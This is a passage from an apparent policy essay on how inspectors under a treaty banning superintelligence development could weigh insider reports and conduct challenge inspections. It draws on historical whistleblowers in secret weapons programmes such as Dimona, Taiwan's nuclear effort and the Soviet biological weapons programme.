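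Several reports about the same project are stronger evidence than one, but perhaps not by as much as they seem. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models a person who may have abused several potential victims. When the punishment is heavy, each victim wants to accuse only if others will too, and the accusations can become almost worthless as evidence. This happens partly because an offender in the model who has abused one victim is less likely to abuse another, whereas colleagues on a secret AI project would all see the same violation. But the colleagues might still wait for each other or copy each other's stories, so inspectors should try to find out whether the reports have separate origins.

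### How much a report should change inspectors' minds

Inspectors can use Bayes' theorem to combine a report with what they already believed. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a country has a secret project. If it has one, there is a 40 per cent chance that inspectors will receive a credible report within a given period. If it has none, there is still a 4 per cent chance, because people make mistakes and lie.

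In 1,000 such cases, 50 would involve a secret project, and 20 of those would produce a report. The other 950 would produce 38 false reports. Of the 58 reports, 20 would be true, so a report raises the probability of a secret project from 5 to about 34 per cent. The remaining 942 cases would produce no report, and 30 of them would involve a secret project, so the absence of a report lowers the probability only to about 3 per cent.

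The table shows how the probability changes in other circumstances, each starting from 5 per cent.

| What happens | Chance of a secret project (per cent) |
|---|---|
| No report | 3 |
| One credible report | 34 |
| Two reports with separate origins | 84 |
| One report, when false reports are five times as common | 10 |
| One report, then an inspection that finds nothing | 14 |
| One report, then a refusal to admit inspectors | 68 |

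The fifth row assumes that an inspection would find a real project 70 per cent of the time, since the organisers may have moved the chips or the informant may have got the address wrong. An inspection that finds nothing therefore still leaves more suspicion than there was before the report. The last row assumes that a guilty government would refuse entry 80 per cent of the time and an innocent one, protecting other military secrets, 20 per cent. On these numbers, a refusal is strong evidence of a violation but well short of proof.

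Years without a report are less reassuring if some secret projects are so well vetted that nobody ever reports them. Suppose inspectors start with a 5 per cent chance that a secret project exists, and that such a project has a 40 per cent chance of being reported each year. If each year were independent, five years of silence would reduce the chance of a secret project to about 0.5 per cent. But suppose instead that half of all secret projects are never reported and the other half have an 80 per cent chance of a report each year. The average in the first year is still 40 per cent, but after five years of silence the chance of a secret project is about 3 per cent. Almost all of that remaining chance comes from the well-vetted projects, because the others would probably have been reported by then.

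If a single report has a 34 per cent chance of being true, about two out of three such reports would be false, so it would be unfair to accuse a government publicly. But a one-in-three chance that somebody is secretly building superintelligence is far too high to ignore, so inspectors would need a response that didn't presume guilt.

### Floods of false reports

Rotblat worried about hoaxes, which a government planning to violate a treaty might organise itself. Repeated false alarms could overwhelm inspectors, cause international crises and persuade people that the reporting system was useless. He compared the problem to hoax bomb calls, which disrupt airports but that societies have learned to handle.

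AI makes the tactic easier. According to Mulligan, fabricators can use language models to invent a plausible career, organisation and flow of secrets, and can run the models on their own computers to avoid leaving traces online. Convincing fake photographs and documents used to require an intelligence agency's help, but now almost anyone can make them. Governments gain less because they could always forge a good document, but they can now produce thousands of decent ones that differ in style and detail.

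The draft limits inspections of suspected sites to 20 a year in each country. If a cheating government sent in 200 invented addresses alongside the one true report, and inspectors couldn't tell them apart, 20 inspections would have about a 10 per cent chance of including the real site. A government could also report itself many times to use up the year's inspections early.

Inspectors could discard most invented sites by checking for power lines and cooling equipment, unless the hoaxers had picked real industrial buildings. Reports made in person are much harder to mass-produce. A government could order loyal employees to lie to inspectors in person, but each of them would then know about the plan and could expose it. The penalties Rotblat wanted for false reports would help less, because the government behind the hoaxes would be responsible for enforcing them.

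Inspectors should also be slow to blame the country that the false reports describe. A rival might have sent the reports to embarrass that country or to get inspectors into its sensitive sites. Even if inspectors could stop floods of false reports, one convincing liar could still do harm. Curveball, an Iraqi defector, invented an account of weapons laboratories that helped to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

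### From suspicion to inspection

Inspectors have several options short of a surprise visit. Baker and colleagues suggest that they first ask the government for an explanation, preferably through a permanent commission of experts. Inspectors could then open a focused investigation with more interviews and more frequent checks and, if necessary, get access to information that companies normally keep secret. In an emergency, they could demand that a country switch off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate.

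These steps work better for odd readings at a known data centre than for an informant's report of a hidden one. If inspectors asked about a particular building, the organisers would learn what the inspectors knew and perhaps who had told them. Extra checks would be safer if they looked like part of the normal random sample. An emergency pause would apply only to declared clusters, so a hidden one could keep running.

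The draft provides for challenge inspections of hidden sites. A state can request one, or the verification body's own analysts can bring their findings to its Executive Council. If a majority of the council agrees, the country to be inspected has 24 hours to let inspectors in. During that time, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. The verification body would choose inspectors from lists it maintains in advance, and both the inspected country and the one that requested the inspection must approve them. The inspectors may tell the council only what is relevant to the treaty.

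Access within 24 hours is fast enough to catch a large data centre. Ten thousand H100s would fill about 1,250 servers weighing about 130 kilograms each, and the cooling equipment and power connections would remain even if somebody removed the chips. But a small cluster of two or three servers could leave in a van before anyone arrived to watch the site, so keeping the vote secret would matter more than getting access within 24 hours.

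An inspection might also prove little about restricted research, because the chips could be legal. Inspectors would need evidence of what the researchers had used them for, and someone can delete code in minutes. Scher suggests international search warrants for files and computers as well as buildings, since researchers usually write down their ideas and results. An international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve each warrant. An informant who could say where the notes or backups were would be especially useful.

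The council is a more serious weakness. Its first members, the United States and China, are also the countries most able to run a secret project. If they were the only two members, a majority would require both votes, and either could block an inspection of itself. A larger council would prevent this, but a suspect could still pressure allies and trading partners. A majority of the council can also change the limit of 20 inspections, so a powerful suspect might persuade it to lower that number.

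The Chemical Weapons Convention has a better voting rule. A challenge inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council's members vote to stop it within 12 hours. On a council of 15, it would take 12 votes to block an inspection under that rule, while it would take eight to approve one under the draft. But the convention is slower, since a country can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive at its border.

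No state has ever used this right, although the convention has been in force since 1997 and, as Scher notes, does not let the accused state refuse an inspection. The threat of inspection may have deterred violations, but the United States has publicly accused Russia of keeping an undeclared chemical weapons programme and still has not requested an inspection. States may fear that an inspection would find nothing and embarrass them, expose their sources, or lead the accused country to demand one in return.

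Governments might be bolder about superintelligence because a hidden project could threaten their survival. The draft also makes it easier to start an inspection, since the verification body's analysts can raise a case without any state making an accusation. But the council still has to vote, and its members would have the same reasons to hesitate. One remedy is to let the head of the verification body order a few of the 20 inspections each year without a vote, and to require the head to use all of those few. Inspections would then be routine, so a government could not assume that an inspection meant one of its own people had reported it.

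## What insiders did in real secret weapons programmes

Nobody has yet had to hide a superintelligence project from inspectors, so the best evidence on how insiders behave comes from secret weapons programmes. The table lists seven. The workforce figures are rough and include many people who knew little about what their work was for.

| Programme | People employed | Years hidden | How it came out | What the insider suffered |
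|---|---|---|---|---|
| US atomic bomb | 129,000 at its peak | 3 | Spies told Moscow; the public learned from Hiroshima | One spy, Klaus Fuchs, served 9 years in prison |
| Israeli nuclear weapons | 2,700 at the main site, 150 in the secret plant | About 20 | A technician told a newspaper | Abduction, 18 years in prison |
| Taiwanese nuclear weapons | Over 1,100 at the main institute | About 20, on and off | Inspectors, spies and the institute's deputy director | Exile |
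| Soviet biological weapons | Up to 70,000 | 14 in breach of a treaty | An institute director defected | Exile |
| Soviet and Russian nerve agents | No reliable figure | About 20 | A chemist told newspapers | Jail and a trial |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Several thousand | About 10 | Defeat in war, then a defector | Exile |
| Iranian uranium enrichment | No reliable figure | About 17 | An exile group held a press conference | Unknown |

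### Vanunu, Chang and Mirzayanov

Mordechai Vanunu was a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985. An underground plant there extracted plutonium for bombs. Only 150 of the centre's 2,700 employees worked in it, and they needed a special pass, according to Seymour Hersh's *The Samson Option*, which Exploring Real History (2018) reproduces. *Revealed*, the Sunday Times story based on Vanunu's evidence (Hounam, 1986), reported that the plant had escaped both spy satellites and independent inspectors in the 1960s because it lay beneath a little-used building.

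Vanunu smuggled a camera into the centre and took about 60 photographs. He later lost his job when the centre laid off 180 people, and by then security staff were worried about his contacts with Arab students. In 1986 he gave his story to the Sunday Times, which questioned him for four weeks and showed the material to nuclear experts. The experts concluded that Israel had 100 to 200 nuclear weapons, about ten times the earlier estimate.

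The weeks spent checking Vanunu's story may have led to his capture. In Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, Hounam recalls that Vanunu grew irritated with the delay and began taking walks alone in London. He met a woman who turned out to work for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and flew with her to Rome, where agents seized him before the story appeared. An Israeli court convicted him of treason in a closed trial, according to the Arms Control Association's *Vanunu Released From Prison* (2004). He served 18 years, much of it in solitary confinement, and Index on Censorship reports that Israel later jailed him again for talking to foreigners. Inspectors under a superintelligence ban would also need time to check an informant's report, and the informant could be in danger while they did so.

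Vanunu's evidence showed that the plant existed but did not settle how much plutonium it produced. He described an output of about 36 kilograms a year. *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor* (Glaser and Miller, 2011) calculates that this would need a reactor power of about 140 megawatts. Some analysts doubt that the reactor ever ran at that level, because satellite photographs show no change in its cooling towers. However, Israel could have upgraded the equipment inside them. Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the plant broke no treaty that others could enforce. The Israeli government still neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons.

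Chang Hsien-yi's information had a much larger effect. He was deputy director of Taiwan's Institute of Nuclear Energy Research, which hid military work behind a civilian programme and had more than 1,100 staff by 1985, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear Weapons*. The CIA recruited him in the early 1980s. In January 1988 he sent his wife and three children on holiday to Japan, then flew to the United States on a false passport from the CIA. His wife learned that he was a spy from a letter a stranger handed her in Tokyo.

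Chang told the BBC, in *The man who helped prevent a nuclear crisis*, that the 1986 Chernobyl accident had made him question whether Taiwan should have nuclear weapons. He also feared that ambitious politicians would use them to try to retake mainland China. But he said the most important reason he agreed to help was that the Americans went to great lengths to assure him of his safety. He took no documents because the Americans already had the evidence and only needed someone to corroborate it.

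The United States made Taiwan end the programme within a month. Taiwan depended on the United States for military protection and reactor fuel, so it could not resist. Workers filled the secret plutonium plant with concrete, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*, a summary of a book on the case. The summary also credits international inspectors with detecting suspicious activity at several key points. Chang settled in Idaho. His arrest warrant expired in 2000, but he has never returned to Taiwan, and he did not see his parents again before they died.

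The United States could have acted sooner. Chang had informed for six years before the CIA took him out of Taiwan, according to a bookseller's description of *Taiwan's Former Nuclear Weapons Program*. American officials acted because Taiwan's president was dying and they feared that a general would seize power and order a bomb built. An intelligence agency may prefer to leave a good source in place, whereas inspectors enforcing a superintelligence ban would want to stop a project early.

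Vil Mirzayanov was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet nerve agents, and he headed its department for countering foreign technical espionage. In 1991 and 1992 he revealed in Moscow newspapers that the institute had created a new class of nerve agents, now called Novichok, and was still working on them while Russia negotiated a treaty to ban chemical weapons. The security service arrested him in October 1992. Prosecutors put him on trial in secret in early 1994, then dropped the case that March after protests from scientists and foreign governments.

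Mirzayanov's disclosure encouraged at least one colleague to speak out. Vladimir Uglev, a leading designer of the weapons, came forward in early 1993, relying on his immunity as an elected local councillor, according to *Post Soviet Sakharovs*. Both men had told the truth, but members of the Chemical Weapons Convention took a quarter of a century to add the Novichok agents to its lists of controlled chemicals. They did so in 2019, the year after someone used one of the agents to poison the former Russian intelligence officer Sergei Skripal in England.

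### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The largest known violation of an arms control treaty, the Soviet biological weapons programme, lasted 14 years before an insider exposed it. The Biological Weapons Convention came into force in March 1975. A British draft would have banned research and provided for inspections, but American and Soviet negotiators removed both provisions. The Soviet leadership had already approved a large expansion of its programme. *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg 2014) counts between 40 and 50 research, development and production facilities.

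*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek put the Soviet biological weapons programme's total workforce at about 70,000. Alibek was a former deputy head of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm. About 40,000 of the workers were at Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. These figures are uncertain, because The Spectator (1993) gave Biopreparat only 25,000 employees.

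Slides from the University of Maryland (2013) describe how the organisers kept so many people quiet. Each institute had three levels of cover. The organisers told most staff that the work was civilian, and about 15 per cent of it was. They told others that it was defensive research. Only people with the highest clearance officially knew that the aim was to make weapons. At Vector, a virus institute in Siberia, that was 30 of the 4,200 staff. But Igor Domaradsky, a senior scientist, thought that only a child could have failed to understand what the work was for.

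Scientists at the Soviet agency Biopreparat later said that nobody had told them about the Biological Weapons Convention. *Pravda*, the Communist Party's newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but left out the articles setting out what it banned. Soviet military scientists knew about the treaty, but their superiors told them that the United States was cheating too. Until 1971, American agencies had used a double agent to persuade Moscow that they still had a secret biological programme. Leitenberg found no sign that this deception influenced the Soviet decision to cheat, but an insider who heard that the United States was cheating had no way of checking.

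Ordinary citizens also saw signs of the programme. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Officials blamed tainted meat and confiscated hospital records. Two local pathologists secretly kept tissue samples and notes, which later helped show that the victims had inhaled the bacteria. They published their findings in 1993, after the Soviet Union collapsed.

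Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989. He revealed a programme ten times larger than British or American intelligence had estimated, according to the Federation of American Scientists. In May 1990 the British and American ambassadors delivered a protest in Moscow. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) uses internal Soviet documents to show that officials decided to continue the cover-up and misled one another as well as the West. When Alibek took a written denial to a deputy foreign minister, the minister said he knew none of it was true.

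Western leaders and diplomats raised the matter as many as 15 times in the next 14 months, without success. British and American experts visited some sites in January 1991 and came away more suspicious. President Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. Alibek defected that autumn. He had been responsible for about 32,000 employees, according to *Testimony of Dr. Kenneth Alibek* (1999), so few informants could have known more. Even so, Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that Russia had still not opened its three main military laboratories.

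Everything outsiders have learned from former staff of the Soviet biological weapons programme came from its civilian arm. Zilinskas (2016) notes in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* that none of the military officers who ran the programme has spoken of it except to deny that it existed or was offensive. The military had stricter secrecy and probably more loyal staff. A government building superintelligence in secret would have the same reasons to put the project under military control.

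### The Manhattan Project

The Manhattan Project employed nearly 129,000 people at its peak, according to AI Frontiers, and the American public did not learn what it was until the bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945. Most workers at the uranium plants in Tennessee did not know what they were making. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, was not on any map. Its staff could discuss their work only with close colleagues and had to report contact with anyone outside their usual circles.

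These measures did not stop people who wanted to help the Soviet Union. Fuchs, a German-born physicist, gave his Soviet contact a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, who joined Los Alamos at 18, independently passed on information and later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. American officials did not discover either man's spying until after the war. Fuchs went to prison in Britain in 1950, while Hall never faced trial.

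People who objected to the project on moral grounds behaved differently. Rotblat, who later argued that citizens should have a duty to report secret weapons, left Los Alamos in late 1944 after learning that Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb. He agreed not to tell his colleagues why. In July 1945 Szilard and dozens of other scientists in Chicago petitioned the president not to use the bomb on Japan without first offering it terms of surrender. They sent the petition through official channels, and it never reached him.

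Rotblat and Szilard worked during a war, with no treaty to enforce and no international body to approach. Their conduct still suggests that some people who lose faith in a secret project will resign or complain to their superiors without telling anyone outside. That is a good reason to interview former AI researchers, as *Article IX* proposes.

### Who found Natanz?

At a press conference in Washington in August 2002, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group that opposes the Islamic Republic, named two secret nuclear sites, including one at Natanz. The group described Natanz as a fuel production plant. That December the Institute for Science and International Security used satellite images to identify it as a uranium enrichment plant. Inspectors first visited in February 2003.

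The exile group says its supporters inside Iran supplied the information. But American intelligence had apparently been watching Natanz already, and Hersh and other journalists have reported that Israeli intelligence gave the group its information. Natanz may therefore be a rare example of citizens exposing a secret nuclear plant, or an intelligence agency may have used the exiles to publish what it already knew without revealing its own sources. Nothing published settles which it was, so Natanz is poor evidence that insiders report.

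The dispute mattered little to the inspectors, who only needed to know where the plant was. Iran argued that it had not yet had to declare the plant because it had not brought any nuclear material there. It later admitted testing centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, with undeclared material elsewhere. Exposure led to inspections and years of negotiation but did not end the programme. Iran suspended enrichment for a time and resumed it in 2006.

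### Iraq

Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found nothing wrong. Meanwhile, several thousand people were working on a secret bomb programme, some in buildings next to the ones being inspected. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* notes that most of this work was outside the scope of ordinary inspections. No one in the programme is known to have reported it before the war.

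After Iraq's defeat, an engineer surrendered to American forces and described the giant electromagnets that the programme used to enrich uranium. In June 1991 inspectors chased a convoy carrying the equipment away, and Iraqi guards fired warning shots. By then the Security Council had given inspectors much wider powers, so they could act on information that earlier inspectors would have struggled to use.

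Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes, fled to Jordan in August 1995 and talked to UN inspectors. The inspectors had already traced imports of tens of tonnes of bacterial growth medium that Iraq could not explain, and a month before Kamel fled, Iraq had admitted producing biological agents. After he left, the government took inspectors to a chicken farm containing hundreds of thousands of pages of weapons documents and admitted loading biological agents into bombs and missile warheads. Iraqi officials apparently expected Kamel to reveal everything, so his departure probably did as much to expose the programmes as anything he told the inspectors.

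Kamel also said that Iraq had destroyed its banned weapons. Inspectors kept this confidential, and it did not become public until early 2003. In February 1996 he accepted a promise of pardon and returned to Iraq, where gunmen killed him within days. Every Iraqi scientist whom inspectors later hoped to interview would have known about the killing.

In November 2002 the Security Council gave inspectors the right to interview Iraqis in private, in Iraq or abroad, and to take the interviewees' families out of the country with them. On 7 March 2003 the chief inspector, Hans Blix, told the council that his team had asked 38 people for private interviews and ten had accepted on the UN's terms. Others had wanted an official or a tape recorder in the room. Nobody had gone abroad for an interview by the time the inspectors left Iraq later that month.

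The American government took this reluctance as a sign that Saddam was intimidating the scientists, and many of them probably were afraid. But the American-led team that searched Iraq after the invasion found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that the nuclear programme had ended in 1991. Most scientists would therefore have had no secret weapons to reveal, even if they had felt safe. An inspector may be unable to tell whether a scientist is frightened or has nothing to report.

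One Iraqi did report secret weapons, but he made the story up. Rafid al-Janabi, a chemical engineer whom intelligence agencies code-named Curveball, sought asylum in Germany in 1999 and told German intelligence that he had worked on germ laboratories hidden in trucks. The Germans gave the Americans almost no direct access to him, but a US military intelligence agency circulated about 100 reports based on his claims. Secretary of State Colin Powell presented the story to the UN Security Council in February 2003.

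Three days later UN inspectors searched the site where Curveball said the trucks had been. They found a solid wall where he had described an entrance, and no trace of germs. The invasion went ahead the following month. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted that he had lied to help bring down Saddam. The inspectors found evidence against his story only after the United States had based its case on it.

### What the cases have in common

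Having a large workforce did not reliably lead insiders to report a programme. If the Soviet programme had 70,000 people throughout the 14 and a half years before Pasechnik defected, it used about a million person-years of work before anyone exposed it. At Dimona, 2,700 people over 20 years comes to 54,000 person-years, with one known disclosure.

The rates are higher for fully informed people. The 150 people in Dimona's secret plant spent about 3,000 person-years there. If Biopreparat gave its top clearance to the same share of staff as Vector did, fewer than 300 of its 40,000 people had it, and they spent about 4,200 person-years in the programme before Pasechnik left. One fully informed person exposed each programme, a rate of about 1 in 3,000 to 4,200 per year.

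The two figures agree partly by luck, since the Soviet one relies on a single institute and many people without the clearance must have guessed the truth. At these rates, a secret AI project in which 150 people knew the truth would have a 10 to 14 per cent chance of exposure within three years and 30 to 39 per cent within ten. Legal protection, rewards and a safe channel, none of which Vanunu or Pasechnik had, might raise the rate.

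The known informants were also unusually senior. Chang, Pasechnik, Alibek and Kamel had all directed or helped to direct the work they revealed. Senior people know more and are more likely to be able to travel. No electrician or other support worker is known to have exposed any of these programmes, which weakens the hope that such staff would expose a hidden data centre. Some may have informed intelligence agencies that never revealed their names.

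Most insiders spoke up as they left or afterwards. Vanunu had lost his job, Alibek had resigned, and Pasechnik and Kamel could talk only once they were abroad. Mirzayanov is a partial exception because he published his first article while still working at the institute, which then dismissed him. Chang is a clearer exception because he informed the CIA from inside for years. By the time an insider leaves, the project may have been running for years.

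Insiders usually went to a foreign government or a newspaper, partly because they had nowhere else to go. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the chemical weapons treaty did not yet have an organisation to enforce it. Chang could have gone to the international inspectors who visited his institute, but he worked with the CIA, which could get his family out and was backed by a government that could force Taiwan to stop. A verification body would need states willing to do the same for its informants.

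### Programmes missing from the record

This evidence comes from programmes that outsiders eventually learned about, and no one knows how many others stayed secret. South Africa's programme might have stayed secret too if President F. W. de Klerk had not announced in March 1993 that the country had built and dismantled six nuclear weapons. Foreign governments had suspected a programme since 1977, when a Soviet satellite photographed a test site in the Kalahari Desert. By most accounts about 1,000 people took part, but no insider is known to have told inspectors or the press about the finished bombs.

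Leaving out such cases makes insiders look more likely to report than they are. Other gaps have the opposite effect. Intelligence agencies protect their sources, so a programme that satellites seem to have exposed may have had an informant. The book on Taiwan concludes that, contrary to what many people had believed, Chang was not an American spy in the 1970s and someone else was probably informing the United States. Governments may also have abandoned projects because they feared a leak, and deterrence of this kind leaves no trace.

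The calculated rates of 1 in 3,000 to 4,200 could therefore be too high or too low. They are most likely to be too high for the projects that matter most, because a government that vets its staff well is less likely to appear in the record.

### How AI staff might differ

A secret AI project would probably need fewer people than the programmes in the table, and it might finish sooner. The Manhattan Project took three years and stayed secret from the public until it had succeeded, while the Israeli and Soviet programmes ran for 14 years or more before an insider exposed them. If limits on chips stretched such a project to a decade or longer, insiders would have about as much time to act as Vanunu and Pasechnik did.

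AI researchers are also more international than wartime physicists or Soviet biologists. AI Frontiers cites an estimate that nearly half of the top researchers are originally from China. An American project would have to turn many of them away or hire people with relatives and contacts abroad. Isolating staff in a remote town would also be harder. Dean Ball, a policy researcher, told AI Frontiers that top engineers would rather join a startup than live in rural North Dakota. A ban would weaken this objection, because startups could no longer legally offer the same work, and a secret project might be the only employer left for a researcher determined to continue.

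The biggest difference is that AI staff might fear their own product. Weapons scientists could expect a working bomb to kill the enemy, but a superintelligence might kill its own builders and their families. Chang's case suggests that this kind of fear can matter, since he thought Taiwan's bomb might bring war to his own people. A researcher with the same worry would have a personal reason to report before the project finished.

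Insiders who fear a catastrophe do not always report it. In 1942 Edward Teller, one of the physicists designing the atomic bomb, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues correctly calculated that it would not, and the work continued without anyone reporting the worry outside the project. The leaders of a secret superintelligence project would also have experts to reassure their staff, but no one knows how to do a comparable calculation for superintelligence.
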